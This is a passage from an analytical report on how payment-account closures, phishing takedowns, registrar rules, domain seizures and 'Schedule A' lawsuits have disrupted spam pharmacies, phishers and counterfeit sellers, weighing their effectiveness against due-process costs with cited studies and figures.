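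Drug makers' complaints were less comprehensive, and the pill trade was larger, more sophisticated and more profitable. Even so, some pharmacy programmes closed. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, wrote in comments under the Krebs article that RxCashCow and CashAdmin had basically shut down and that fees on new accounts for online pharmacies had roughly doubled.

*Priceless* does not measure whether people received less spam, and it gives no average for how long programmes went without card payments. The best measurement of such a gap is RX-Promotion's 84 days. Affiliates can start advertising for another programme as soon as theirs loses its bank, which suggests that closing a single programme mostly helps its competitors. The top tenth of affiliates brought in 75 to 90% of revenue at the three programmes in *PharmaLeaks*, so a programme that could not pay them reliably risked losing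 most of its sales.

### How sellers adapted

Programmes first tried to keep out the investigators. Some telephoned new customers to check their orders or refused cards from banks that investigators had used. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence. This also put off real customers, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. A few programmes served only existing customers, which protected the programmes but lost them most of their sales.

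Some pharmacies replaced branded pills with generic versions so that drug makers could no longer complain about their trademarks. The pharmacies then had to rely on buyers looking for Viagra to recognise its generic name, sildenafil.

Many merchants also lied about what they sold. Every merchant account has a code for its line of business, and in 2010 nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments that McCoy and colleagues examined had the correct code. After Visa introduced new rules, merchants began to describe themselves as grocers or cosmetics shops, and in the last two months of the study close to 70% of the codes were wrong. One software programme took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. This practice, called transaction laundering, makes accounts harder to find but easier to shut down, because a false description breaks the card network's rules whether or not a brand owner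 complains.

Few sellers managed without card payments. They tried bank transfers, Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin, but Savage wrote that sales fell by about 90% because American customers would not use unfamiliar methods. He expected exceptions where buyers were desperate, as with oxycodone. Sellers have more options now. Some nudify sites, for example, use services that charge a customer's card and pay the merchant in cryptocurrency.

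Later evidence partly bears out Virus Bulletin's warning. As brand owners stepped up their complaints, specialists began selling card processing to counterfeit shops. In *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (2016), McCoy called these services essential to keeping the shops profitable. The specialists set up shell companies, open merchant accounts in the companies' names and try to detect test purchases, Jacob reported in *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks* (2018). In the same piece, McCoy said that the sellers adapted to anything investigators tried, but that accounts were still much more expensive to replace than websites.

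The trade also moved to banks that were harder to threaten. Three Chinese banks processed 97% of 300 test purchases of fake goods, mostly luxury brands, according to NYU Tandon's *Spam Trail Leads to China's Three Largest Banks*. PharmCash had turned to two of these banks. Payments were just as concentrated as before, but the banks had a lot of legitimate business and gave Visa access to a huge market, as Michigan Public (2016) noted. A threat to expel the Bank of China from the network is therefore far less believable than the same threat against a small Latvian bank.

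The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that the IACC had helped close more than 4,900 merchant accounts serving 200,000 websites. That is about 40 websites per account, which shows why brand owners preferred closing accounts to pursuing individual domains. But we can't tell from this figure, or from other counts of removals, whether sales fell.

Payment companies still struggle to spot disguised merchants. Moiseienko (2019) urged Britain's financial regulator to consider reviewing how well financial firms could detect transaction laundering. LegitScript's *Transaction Laundering* (2023) reports that illicit merchants keep finding new ways to do it, though LegitScript benefits if the problem seems serious. BogusBazaar, a network of fake shops, took money through PayPal, Stripe and card processors, according to PaymentsJournal.

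### Harm to customers and the due-process objection

Some customers lost a cheap source of medicine. Ten tablets of generic Viagra cost about $43 at GlavMed, while the branded version cost about $194 from legitimate sellers. About 15% of GlavMed's orders were for chronic or acute illnesses, and *PharmaLeaks* presumes that these customers wanted to save money. How much they lost depends on the drugs' quality, which the study did not test. Many of RX-Promotion's customers, however, were buying addictive painkillers without a prescription.

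The more general objection is that private companies can destroy a business without a court finding that it did anything wrong. Bridy points out that the 2011 agreement makes the accused merchant prove its innocence. The merchant can ask the payment company to reconsider, but nobody outside the company reviews the decision, and the account can stay closed in the meantime. Even a merchant with a credible defence may lose its account if the brand owner promises to cover the payment company's legal costs, which Bridy argues in effect gives the brand owner the final say.

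Card networks can also impose one country's law on another. In 2006 Visa and MasterCard stopped serving AllofMP3.com, a Russian music site that was legal in Russia at the time, at the request of the record industry. The site's owner sued Visa in Russia and won, but by then Russia had changed its law and the loss of card payments had already harmed the site.

Governments can use the same power against speech. PayPal, Visa and MasterCard cut off donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010 after it published leaked American documents. No court had ordered them to, but American lawmakers' staff had put pressure on Visa and MasterCard. WikiLeaks's founder, Julian Assange, said the blockade cost it 95% of its revenue. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2015) and other groups argued in a court brief that payment companies are vulnerable to pressure from officials who want to silence speakers.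 Switching to a smaller payment company seldom helps, because these companies are themselves bound by agreements with Visa and MasterCard, as the free-speech group FIRE notes.

Supporters reply that merchants agree to the card networks' rules when they open an account, and that a test purchase is good evidence that a merchant has broken those rules. Savage told Krebs that one advantage of the method was that it didn't need a judge. A brand owner who had to sue in Azerbaijan, Latvia and Mauritius would probably take longer to win than a seller would to open another account. The agreement also partly addresses the complaint about foreign law, since it requires banks to end only a merchant's service to American cardholders.

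Bridy reports that by October 2012 no merchant had disputed a complaint made through the IACC's system. This suggests brand owners mostly chose obvious targets, although an innocent merchant might have thought it pointless to appeal to the company that had just closed its account. The WikiLeaks case is harder to defend because nobody had used even this limited procedure.

An independent appeal would make the system fairer with little loss of effectiveness, since sellers of fake pills would rarely have valid grounds to appeal. *Paypal is New Money* (Douglas, 2017) proposes a different reform, which would give payment companies protection modelled on the American law that shields websites from copyright claims if they remove infringing material when notified. That would reduce their fear of lawsuits from rights owners, but a wrongly accused merchant would still need a way to get its account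 back.

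## Phishing: taking down websites

Unlike pill sellers, who needed a bank that would process card payments for months, a phisher may need a website for less than a day to collect passwords through a fake login page. Banks therefore press hosts and registrars to remove the page quickly. Removal reduces the harm, but most victims have usually visited the page before the security industry knows it exists.

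Between September 2024 and May 2025, the DNS Research Federation, which studies the domain name system, received an average of 10,000 reports of phishing and malware a day. Some of these were repeat reports about the same domain.

### How long a phishing site lasts

In early 2007, most phishing pages were hosted on hacked computers or free web space. For *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2007) collected phishing reports for eight weeks and checked each site twice an hour until it disappeared.

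| Type of site | Number | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing sites | 1,695 | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| Rock-phish domains | 421 | 95 hours | 55 hours |
| Fast-flux domains | 57 | 196 hours | 111 hours |

The mean lifetime of ordinary phishing sites is three times the median because a few stayed up for a very long time. Hosts removed 57% of ordinary sites within a day of the first report, but one lasted more than seventeen weeks.

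One gang, rock-phish, ran the longer-lived sites. It used hacked computers only to relay visitors to a hidden server, which held up to 20 fake bank sites at once. When a host cleaned up one computer, the gang's domains switched to another. The gang then introduced fast-flux, in which each domain pointed to five computers for a short time and then to another five. Its fast-flux domains used 4,287 IP addresses during the study, so cleaning up individual computers was almost useless. A registrar could still stop a site by suspending its domain.

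Registrars had to learn to take down phishing domains. When the gang began using .hk and .cn domains, they lasted much longer in the first month than they did later. The same was true of phishing sites on one Italian free web host. A phisher can therefore gain time by moving to a supplier that has not dealt with phishing before, whereas a pill seller loses money by changing banks.

To estimate how many people these sites deceived, Moore and Clayton used visitor statistics that were public on some hacked servers. They also examined 414 sets of details submitted to phishing sites and judged that about half were real. Many of the rest were insults. They concluded that a typical site had about 18 victims if the host removed it within a day of the first report, and about eight more for each further day it stayed online.

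An ordinary site that lasted the average 61 hours would therefore have about 30 victims. At $572 per victim, a figure from the research firm Gartner, ordinary phishing sites cost about $160 million a year. If hosts had removed every site after exactly one day, the number of victims per site would have fallen by 40%, from 30 to 18. These figures are rough because the daily visitor counts came from only 20 sites. The counts also leave out one site that drew over 500 responses in a day, because some of its data was missing.

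Removing a phishing site late is still worthwhile. Light Blue Touchpaper (2009), a security blog, reported that phishers were still sending new spam for 75% of the sites that had survived a week and about 60% of those that had survived a month.

### Takedown companies that did not share their lists

Many banks hire specialist companies to get phishing sites removed. These companies said they removed sites within hours, but Moore and Clayton repeatedly measured average lifetimes of days. *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) explains the gap by comparing two such companies' lists of phishing sites. Often one company knew about a site imitating a bank, while the company that bank had hired did not. Moore told Harvard Magazine that this was true of more than a third of all pages imitating banks.

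Phishing sites stayed up about five days longer when the bank's own contractor never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned late. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* estimates that these delays put $326 million a year at risk. The estimate uses the same rough model as the 2007 study and covers only two companies' lists, although several more companies were in the business.

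Moore and Clayton proposed that the companies share their lists, as antivirus companies had shared malware samples since the early 1990s. Eric Olson of Cyveillance, a company in this business, objected in the comments that finding phishing sites is expensive. He argued that the best companies would stop investing or leave the market if they had to give their findings to weaker competitors.

That is a serious objection to forcing the companies to share their lists without payment, but not a reason to doubt that sharing would shorten the sites' lives. The banks would gain most from shared lists and already pay the companies, so they could require sharing in their contracts and pay more for it.

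### Most victims arrive before detection

The 2007 study began timing each site when someone reported it. To find out what happened before that, Oest, Zhang and colleagues worked with a large financial company that phishers often imitated (*Sunrise to Sunset*, 2020). Many fake pages load images or scripts from the real company's website, or send victims there after stealing their details. In both cases, the victim's browser contacts the company's servers and usually reveals the fake page's address. If the victim has logged in before, the company may also recognise the account.

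Oest and colleagues matched a year of these records, from October 2018 to September 2019, to lists of known phishing addresses. They found 4.8 million visits from people with known accounts. The method detected about 39% of the known phishing hostnames that imitated the company. It would miss phishers who copied every image and never sent victims back to the company's site.

The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last:

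- Nearly nine hours after the first visit, the phishing address appeared on a list used by the security industry. About 63% of the victims had already visited.
- Browser warnings took about seven more hours to reach their full effect.
- The last victim arrived a little over 12 hours after detection.

Even if hosts had removed every page as soon as it was detected, most victims would already have visited. Reports from the public would not solve this, because the first one arrived an average of 9.6 hours after the emails started. At least 7.4% of the identified visitors later suffered a fraudulent transaction, typically about five days after visiting. A bank that knows who visited can therefore often secure their accounts before the fraud happens, as the company in the study did for tens of thousands of people.

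These averages don't show that a few campaigns were very large. The biggest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the identified visits, and the largest stayed active on one hacked domain for almost nine months. Phishers kept such campaigns going by showing harmless pages to security companies' scanners, a technique called cloaking. Some displayed a fake notice that the host had already suspended the site. When Oest and colleagues reported individual addresses, the phishers moved the page to another address on the same server.

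### Why blocking can work better than removal

All the major browsers check the addresses people visit and warn them about known phishing sites. Oest and colleagues estimated how much these warnings helped by comparing victims whose browsers had built-in warnings to all victims. Attacks were 72% as effective an hour after detection as before it, and 44% as effective after two hours. From the seventh hour, the figure stayed below 10%.

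Google's list of dangerous sites is a better chokepoint than any single host. Chrome, Safari and Firefox, which all used the list, accounted for 81% of the victim traffic in the study. A phisher who switches hosts still can't change which browser the victims use. A browser company can also block a phishing page without the cooperation of a host in another country. If the page is on a hacked website, the company can block it and leave the rest of the site up, whereas suspending the domain would harm the innocent owner.

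But blocking, like removal, depends on detection, so cloaking delays both. Blocking also protects only people whose browser has the feature. Samsung's browser, which accounted for 8% of the traffic, apparently did not. Removal protects everyone, so it remains useful after the warnings appear.

### Making it harder to register domains

Since detection often comes too late, registrars could try to stop phishers from getting domains. In *INFERMAL*, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) examined which registrars phishers choose. They identified 14,474 domains that phishers had registered between August 2023 and January 2024 or shortly before, and recorded the prices and policies of the registrars that sold them. Nearly half of the domains cost $2 or less.

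They then compared 1,066 combinations of registrar and domain ending. The table gives the difference in the number of phishing domains associated with each feature, holding the others constant.

| Feature of the registrar or domain ending | Difference in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| Software can open accounts or register domains automatically | 401% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Each extra dollar of discount | 49% more |
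| Accepts cryptocurrency | 30% more |
| Each dollar off the registration price | 7% more |
| Restrictions on who can register | 63% fewer |
| Checks an email address or phone number before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Free security certificates | 81% fewer |

The last row is a reason not to read these figures as effects. Free certificates make a phishing site look more trustworthy, so they are unlikely to drive phishers away. The association probably reflects something else about the registrars that offer them. The model also doesn't include how many domains each registrar sells in total, and a registrar with automated registration may simply have more customers of every kind.

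A second comparison, between phishing domains and legitimate ones, partly deals with this. A $10 discount was associated with 14% higher odds that a domain was malicious, and restrictions with 19% lower odds. The ordinary price and the payment methods made no clear difference. The evidence is therefore most convincing for discounts and restrictions, but their effects look much smaller than in the first comparison.

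Many registrars lacked even simple precautions. Nosyk and colleagues tried to add the name "facebook-login-page" to the shopping basket at each registrar, and only two blocked it. Another registrar's automatic suggestion tool recommended the name for an official Facebook login page.

Stricter checks at some registrars may just send phishers elsewhere, as happened when China tightened its .cn rules. Nosyk and colleagues expect that if every registrar checked identities, phishers might use stolen identities or hack more legitimate websites. Eight of the 20 largest campaigns that Oest and colleagues found already used hacked domains, so no check at registration would have stopped them.

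### ICANN's duties for registrars

ICANN, which sets the rules for registrars and for the registries that run most domain endings, funded the study (ICANN, *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study*, 2025). On 5 April 2024, ICANN began enforcing new contract terms. A registrar with actionable evidence that a customer is using a domain for phishing must now act promptly to stop or disrupt the abuse. Previously, the contracts required registrars to deal with complaints but did not clearly specify what they had to do, or by when.

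ICANN's enforcement led registrars to suspend 2,528 domains in the first two months, according to ICANN (2024). *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, by the registrar NiceNIC, relays a total of more than 25,000 by April 2026, from nearly 530 investigations. That total is small compared with 10,000 reports a day, although registrars also suspend many domains without prompting from ICANN.

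The DNS Research Federation measured how quickly registrars and registries disable reported domains. They disabled 13% within 24 hours in September 2024 and 20% by early 2025. The share disabled within seven days rose from 20% to about 55%. The measurements began five months after the new terms took effect and have no comparison group, so the improvement may have other causes. SIDN, the company that runs the Dutch .nl domain, also concluded after one year, in *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, that the handling of reports had clearly improved.

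Other measurements of takedown speed give very different results. The NetBeacon Institute found that 80 to 90% of reported domains were dealt with within a month, but it allows more time and, the Federation believes, also counts action by hosts. In the INFERMAL study, the average phishing domain stayed up for only about an hour after appearing on a blocklist, but Nosyk and colleagues included only domains that were disabled within a month. They also found that reporting a domain to its registrar made little difference, perhaps because registrars already watched the same blocklists.

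Suspending a phishing site's domain within an hour of its being listed is still late if the site had already been reaching victims for nine hours. This may be why Nosyk and colleagues found almost no relationship between how fast registrars suspended domains and how many phishers used those registrars.

Two proposals from 2026 would allow earlier action. ICANN gives registrars 15 days to verify a new customer's contact details, and *DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2026), an ICANN GAC briefing for governments, proposes reconsidering that limit. The average attack in *Sunrise to Sunset* lasted less than a day, so a phisher can use a domain and abandon it two weeks before the check is due.

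The other proposal would make registrars investigate all of a customer's domains after a complaint about one. *ICANN meets June 8* (webhosting.today, 2026) reported that the proposal was on the agenda of ICANN's June meeting but was still at an early stage. Phishers often buy domains in batches, so a single complaint could lead a registrar to phishing sites that have no victims yet. The proposal could also harm innocent customers. In an earlier study cited by Nosyk and colleagues, researchers used known malicious domains to find others registered in the same groups. About 73% of these later appeared on blocklists, which suggests that a registrar should investigate a customer's other domains before suspending them.

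### Phishing sold as a service

Many phishers now rent everything they need. Tycoon 2FA, a subscription service that appeared in 2023, supplied fake Microsoft and Google login pages that could defeat two-step verification. When a victim entered a password and a verification code, the service passed both to the real website, which issued a session cookie, a small file that keeps someone logged in. Tycoon 2FA kept a copy of the cookie for the phisher.

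By mid-2025 the phishing service Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, including more than 30 million emails in one month. Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* estimates 96,000 victims since 2023. Tycoon 2FA looked like an excellent target because so many phishers relied on it.

On 4 March 2026 Europol announced that several companies and police from six countries had seized 330 of the phishing service's domains. Microsoft had brought a civil case to obtain domains from registrars. According to Cloudflare's *Threat brief* (2026), Cloudflare removed programs that the service ran on Cloudflare's network to send security researchers to harmless sites such as Amazon.

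CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that the platform's activity fell to 25% of its earlier level on 4 and 5 March and then recovered completely. The takedown therefore prevented about a day and a half's worth of normal activity, whereas the McColo shutdown prevented roughly 27 days' worth of spam. CrowdStrike, a security company, sees only attacks on its own customers, but it found the same methods still in use and no lasting fall in the number of hijacked accounts.

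The break-even rule helps explain the quick recovery. Even at $10 each, 330 new domains would cost only $3,300. Some of the service's older domains also survived, and no arrests had been reported. The operators kept their software and their subscribers, which would have been much harder to replace. CrowdStrike thinks the operation may have damaged the service's reputation, but gives no figures for lost customers.

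One possible remaining chokepoint was M247 Europe, a Romanian provider whose IP addresses were the typical source of the automated logins to victims' accounts. If M247 had refused the operators' business, they would have had to move, but they may have used it for convenience rather than because they depended on it.

Microsoft and Cloudflare had already seized domains belonging to Tycoon 2FA's main competitor, RaccoonO365, in September 2025. RaccoonO365 also let people with little technical skill run sophisticated campaigns. Its customers could subscribe to Tycoon 2FA instead, so many of them may have switched services rather than stopped phishing.

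### Pages made with AI

AI's ability to write a convincing web page in minutes changes the economics of phishing less than one might expect, because ready-made phishing kits already let people with no technical knowledge set up a site. Suppose a site costs $100 to launch, including $30 for the page, and earns $1,000 a day. The phisher breaks even after 2.4 hours, or after 1.7 hours if AI makes the page free. Few hosts would have removed the site by either point.

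AI may help phishers more by keeping their sites up for longer. Security companies recognise many phishing pages by the files they have in common, so a phisher who generates a different page for each site could be harder to detect. CrowdStrike found that the operators of Tycoon 2FA already use AI to generate convincing decoy pages, which the service shows to visitors whose location does not match the intended victims'.

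AI website builders, which turn a written description into a working site, could give defenders back some control if they also host the sites. A company that hosts a phishing page can read it and delete it, whereas a company whose chatbot only wrote the phishing email cannot recall it. Free web hosts were in a similar position in 2007, and some acted quickly. Moore and Clayton tracked phishing sites on Yahoo's free service and found that half were gone within seven hours of being reported. Yahoo had removed about as many again before they reached a public list of phishing sites. Moore and Clayton suggest that a free host can remove a site at the first sign of phishing because it has no paying customer to upset. A website builder loses this control if the customer can download the page and host it elsewhere.

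## Counterfeit luxury goods: search demotion, domain seizures and frozen seller accounts

A shop selling fake designer handbags has to be easy to find for weeks, whereas a phishing page may need to stay up for only a few hours. In the early 2010s, many of these shops got customers by manipulating Google's search results. Google could push them down the results, and brand owners could go to court to seize their domain names. Both measures could cut a shop's sales, but Google and the brand owners usually acted late and missed most of the shops.

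Brand owners have since turned to sellers on marketplaces such as Amazon, where a court order can freeze a seller's money as well as stop its sales. Such orders can cost a counterfeiter far more than losing a domain, but they also catch innocent sellers.

### How fake shops climbed the search results

A counterfeit of a $2,400 handbag could sell for $250 and cost as little as $20 to make. Wang, Der and colleagues obtained one supplier's shipping records for *Search + Seizure* (2014). The records showed more than 250,000 deliveries in nine months. Authorities in China and the destination countries had seized only about 19,000 other parcels.

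To attract shoppers, search campaigns set up thousands of "doorway" pages, mostly on hacked websites that already ranked well. These pages gave Google's software text full of phrases such as "cheap Louis Vuitton" but sent shoppers who clicked on the search result to the fake shop. Some campaigns displayed the shop in a frame that covered the whole doorway page. Google could detect this only by running the page's code as a browser does, which takes much more computing.

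Wang and colleagues chose 16 brands or types of product and 100 search phrases for each. Every day from November 2013 to July 2014, they collected Google's top 100 results for each phrase. They loaded these pages as a shopper would and as a search engine would, compared the two versions, and checked whether the page led to a shop. They found 2.7 million manipulated results, which promoted more than 7,400 shops through about 27,000 doorway domains. For the five worst-affected brands, 31% to 42% of the top 100 results were manipulated at the peak.

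To work out who was behind the shops, the researchers labelled 491 pages by hand and trained a program to recognise each campaign from its pages' code. It identified the campaign correctly for 87% of the labelled pages held back for testing. The 52 campaigns it could recognise accounted for 58% of the manipulated results but only 11% of the shops. A few operators were therefore responsible for much of the problem, so Google might have achieved more by pursuing whole campaigns than individual pages.

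To estimate sales, Wang and colleagues started 1,408 test orders at 290 shops, noting each order's number and leaving before paying. Many shops numbered their orders in sequence, so if one test order was number 1,000 and another a week later was number 1,070, customers had started about 70 orders that week. The method overstates sales because some real customers also leave before paying, but it can show whether business is rising or falling.

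### Demotion and warning labels

Orders rose and fell with visibility on Google in all four campaigns that Wang and colleagues examined most closely. KEY, the clearest example, used nearly 2,000 doorways to promote shops selling 28 brands. In mid-December 2013, most of its pages disappeared from the top 100 results, and Google labelled about half of the remainder as hacked. Orders slowed soon afterwards, and KEY's shops then stopped processing them.

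Wang and colleagues could not tell whether Google had demoted the pages or KEY had stopped promoting them. If KEY was closing for another reason, its visibility and orders would both have fallen without any action by Google.

Demotion may also need to push pages far down the results. For most of March 2014, a campaign called MOONKIS had almost no pages in the top ten for the search phrases the study tracked, but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. This is only one campaign, and shoppers may have found it through other phrases.

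Google's other measure was to label results "This site may be hacked". The label had little chance to work because Google applied it to only 2.5% of the manipulated results, mainly because it had not flagged most of the hacked sites. Google also usually labelled only a site's home page, although the doorway was often on another page, but labelling every manipulated page on the flagged sites would have raised the share to only about 4%. Shoppers could also click through despite the label, whereas Google made it harder to click through to sites that spread malware.

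Google's label also often came late. Wang and colleagues could measure the delay for 694 doorways, which had promoted shops for an average of 13 to 32 days before Google labelled them. Another 588 doorways already had the label when the researchers first saw them, so the true average may be shorter.

Google was otherwise a good chokepoint. Counterfeit shops could not easily replace it, and it had a reason to act against them because they made its search results worse.

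### Seizing domains in bulk

A brand owner can ask an American court for control of a shop's domain, after which visitors see a legal notice instead of the shop. Legal action against a domain could cost 50 to 100 times the few dollars the shop had paid for it. Brand owners therefore hired specialists who seized hundreds or thousands of domains at a time, often with months between rounds. The table shows Wang and colleagues' findings for the two main specialists, the law firm Greer, Burns & Crain and the company SMGPA.

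| | Greer, Burns & Crain | SMGPA |
|---|---|---|
| Domains listed in court cases, February 2012 to July 2014 | 31,819 | 8,056 |
| Seized shops that appeared in the search results studied | 214 | 76 |
| Average time in the results before seizure | 58 to 68 days | 48 to 56 days |
| Seized shops that redirected customers to a new domain | 130 | 57 |
| Average time taken to redirect them | 7 days | 15 days |
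| Replacement shops that were later seized too | 59 | 22 |

Domain seizures did interrupt sales. When a shop selling fake Abercrombie clothes to British customers lost its domain on 9 February 2014, its orders slowed immediately. Within 24 hours, the campaign behind the shop had pointed its doorways to a new domain. Orders at three of the campaign's other shops continued as before.

The campaign could recover so quickly because its most valuable asset was its position in Google's results, which it kept as long as it had the doorways. Seizing the doorways would have done more damage, but many of them were on hacked sites with innocent owners.

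Some campaigns switched domains before a seizure forced them to. A fake Chanel shop moved to its second domain at the end of June 2014, so the seizure of its first domain on 11 July had no effect on sales.

Suppose a shop sells two bags a day and makes $100 profit on each. In 58 days it makes $11,600. If it loses its domain and takes a week to redirect its customers, it misses $1,400 of profit and pays a few dollars for a new name. A shop seized by SMGPA would lose more, because it would go 15 days without sales, between a quarter and a third of the time it had been trading. But about a third of the seized shops were never seen redirecting customers, and some of these may have closed for good.

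Most shops did not face even this loss, as the 290 seized shops made up only 3.9% of those in the study. In a note on the updated paper, Wang and colleagues say they do not expect their method to find every seized domain, so the true share may be higher. Thousands of shops remained easy to find on Google even though specialists had seized nearly 40,000 domains. Many of those domains may have attracted few shoppers before they were seized.

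Wang and colleagues did not measure the campaigns' profits, but these figures suggest that most could treat seizures as a minor expense. Campaigns sold many brands, while each brand owner acted only against shops misusing its own trademarks, so a campaign that lost a Chanel shop could send more shoppers to its other shops. The researchers' own purchases went through only three banks, so complaints to card networks might have been a better way to reach a whole campaign.

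### Police seizures

Governments seize domains too. In 2010 American customs investigators began Operation In Our Sites, which uses court warrants to take over domains through the American companies that run endings such as .com. Europol, the European Union's police agency, later coordinated similar seizures by European forces. A joint American and European action in November 2012 took 132 domains, and in November 2018 Europol announced the seizure of more than 33,600.

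The increase shows that police became much better at seizing domains in bulk, but not that people bought fewer counterfeits. Announcements also reported some arrests and frozen money, which matter more to a seller than losing a domain. Wang and colleagues' findings on the private seizures give little reason to expect a lasting fall in sales when police take only the domain.

Mistakes can be serious because police seize a domain before its owner can contest the seizure. In November 2010, American investigators seized the domain of Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog accused of copyright infringement. They returned it about a year later without bringing a case.

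### Freezing sellers' accounts

Marketplaces give brand owners a more valuable target, because Amazon or eBay often holds a seller's recent takings. "Schedule A" lawsuits, which take their name from the attached list of defendants, aim to freeze this money before the seller can withdraw it. The law professor Eric Goldman (2023), in *A SAD Scheme of Abusive Intellectual Property Litigation*, describes how a typical case proceeds:

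1. A brand owner searches a marketplace for suspicious listings, sues a large group of sellers together and asks the judge to keep their names secret.
2. The judge grants a temporary restraining order without hearing from the sellers. Such an order should normally expire within 14 days.
3. The brand owner sends the order to the marketplaces, which often freeze each seller's whole account, including money from unrelated products. They may keep it frozen after the order expires to avoid being sued themselves.
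4. The seller may learn of the lawsuit only when the account stops working. The brand owner then offers to settle.
5. The brand owner drops sellers who settle and can also drop those who fight back. It usually wins by default against those who do not appear, and the judge may order the marketplace to hand over their money.

Goldman found 3,217 cases up to December 2022, 88% of them in the federal court in Chicago. Greer, Burns & Crain, which had seized many domains, was one of the Illinois firms bringing them. In later slides, *The “SAD” Scheme*, Goldman estimates 7,700 cases against more than 1.5 million defendants by June 2025. The number of defendants is uncertain because his 2023 estimate assumed about 200 per case, based on one company's lawsuits, and the later figures imply the same average. The later total may also count a seller more than once if several brands sued it.

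The case for these lawsuits is that ordinary enforcement costs counterfeiters too little. A seller who loses a listing can post another, but a seller with $5,000 in a frozen account stands to lose all of it. *Schedule A Litigation Is Not the Problem* (Quinn, 2026) argues that comparing existing enforcement to whack-a-mole is too generous, because existing enforcement fails to hurt counterfeiters. Secrecy matters because a seller who hears of the case in time can empty the account.

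Suing sellers together also makes enforcement more affordable. The court charges $402 to file a case, or about $2 per seller if the case names 200. Goldman calculates that suing each seller separately would have cost brand owners more than $250 million in fees by the end of 2022, though he accepts that they would have sued fewer people.

### Sellers caught without a hearing

Goldman's main objection is that judges hear only the brand owner's side when they make the most important decision. His example is NeoMagic, which usually listed more than 100,000 products. According to NeoMagic's court filing, a brand owner had more than $300,000 of NeoMagic's money frozen over one $4.99 sale, then demanded $9,500 to release it. A seller in that position might pay even with a good defence.

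Another plaintiff, Emojico, owns trademarks for the word "emoji" and sued hundreds of Amazon sellers who had used the word in listings, including one selling a mug with a picture of an emoji on it. Trademark law generally lets sellers use an ordinary word to describe a product. In one group of Emojico's cases, the judge recognised this problem but still awarded $25,000 against each seller who had not appeared in the case, because nobody had raised the defence.

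Goldman acknowledges that it is hard to know how many of these lawsuits are legitimate. Of the 2,688 cases with a recorded outcome, 70% ended in default judgments and 28% in voluntary dismissals. These outcomes don't show how many sellers were innocent, since a seller might fail to appear because it sold fakes and expected to lose, never received proper notice, or could not afford a lawyer. William Stroever, a lawyer Goldman cites, has said that all litigation carries some risk of catching people who did nothing wrong. That is true, but defendants in most lawsuits get to respond before they lose access to their money.

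Marketplaces also bear some of the cost. One of them, Wish, told Goldman that in 2022 it spent over $1.25 million on outside lawyers and had five full-time employees handling these orders. When Wish asked a judge to freeze only the money connected with the alleged infringement, the judge replied that Wish could not object on the sellers' behalf.

### The courts become more sceptical

By mid-2025 one Chicago judge had paused all the Schedule A cases assigned to him. *Pace of Schedule A litigation picks up despite pause* (Ritti, 2025) reported that brand owners kept filing in Chicago in overwhelming numbers. The pause did little to reduce filings because other judges were still accepting the cases.

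In August 2025 Judge John Kness refused to freeze the accounts of sellers accused of copying Royal Enfield motorcycle products. He held that such cases distort court rules and due process in favour of plaintiffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Rejects Common ‘Schedule A’ Practices in Counterfeit Case* (2025). As Chicago became less favourable to plaintiffs, some filed in New Jersey instead. In September 2025 the chief judge there responded to the rise in cases with strict rules, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). The federal court in western Pennsylvania also reviewed its procedures after an increase in cases, though its *“Schedule A” Case Standing Order* accepts that counterfeiting appears to be a serious problem.

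Appeals courts have more influence because their rulings bind the judges below them. In March 2026 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Chicago, overturned a default judgment that relied on screenshots of checkout pages. The screenshots showed that the sellers would ship to Illinois, but the court wanted evidence of actual sales there, according to Law360's *The Biggest TM Rulings of 2026* (2026). A plaintiff who has to buy something from each of 200 sellers would spend much more.

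In May the same court ruled that an international treaty, the Hague Service Convention, forbids serving court papers by email in China if the treaty applies. In that case, the hat brand Kangol had sued 25 sellers, emailed them the papers, won by default and collected money from one seller's Amazon account. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Holds Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service on Chinese Defendants* describes an earlier decision to the same effect by the federal appeals court in New York, which acknowledged the difficulty for brand owners.

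The treaty does not apply if the seller's address is unknown, so plaintiffs may now have an incentive not to look very hard for it. Kangol said it had found conflicting addresses, some for market stalls. In Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Seventh Circuit Limits Email Service to Chinese SAD Scheme Defendants*, Goldman recounts that he looked for the seller while visiting Hangzhou and found it easily.

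Courts also normally require plaintiffs to post a bond, which can compensate a defendant if the freeze turns out to be wrongful. In August 2026 Chicago's chief judge, Virginia Kendall, set a presumed bond of $10,000 per seller. Goldman (2026) calculates in *Judge Kendall Adopts and Enforces a SAD Scheme Standing Order* that a case against 200 sellers would require a $2 million bond. At a 2% fee, the bond would cost the plaintiff $40,000, or $200 per seller, compared with $2 per seller for filing. This makes mass lawsuits that rely on small settlements much less attractive.

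In an earlier case, a judge required a bond of $10,000 per seller, and the plaintiff cut its list from 218 sellers to five. It then sued the other 213 in a new case, hoping for a different judge. Kendall's order may therefore shift lawsuits to other judges, several of whom presume a bond of only $1,000 per seller. Her order also entitles marketplaces to notice and a hearing before she treats them as acting together with a seller.

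In October 2026 Amazon asked to pause court-ordered transfers in more than a dozen cases while it investigated whether sellers were abusing the lawsuits to extract money it had already frozen for other reasons (Law360's *Amazon Flags Possible Abuse In Chicago 'Schedule A' Suits*). Amazon later told a judge it had found Chinese-language videos and posts in which someone described using lawsuits this way (Law360's *Amazon Says Chinese Videos Reveal TM Suit Payout Scheme*). If Amazon is right, a banned seller could recover its money by arranging for a cooperating plaintiff to sue it and win.

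### Identity checks on sellers

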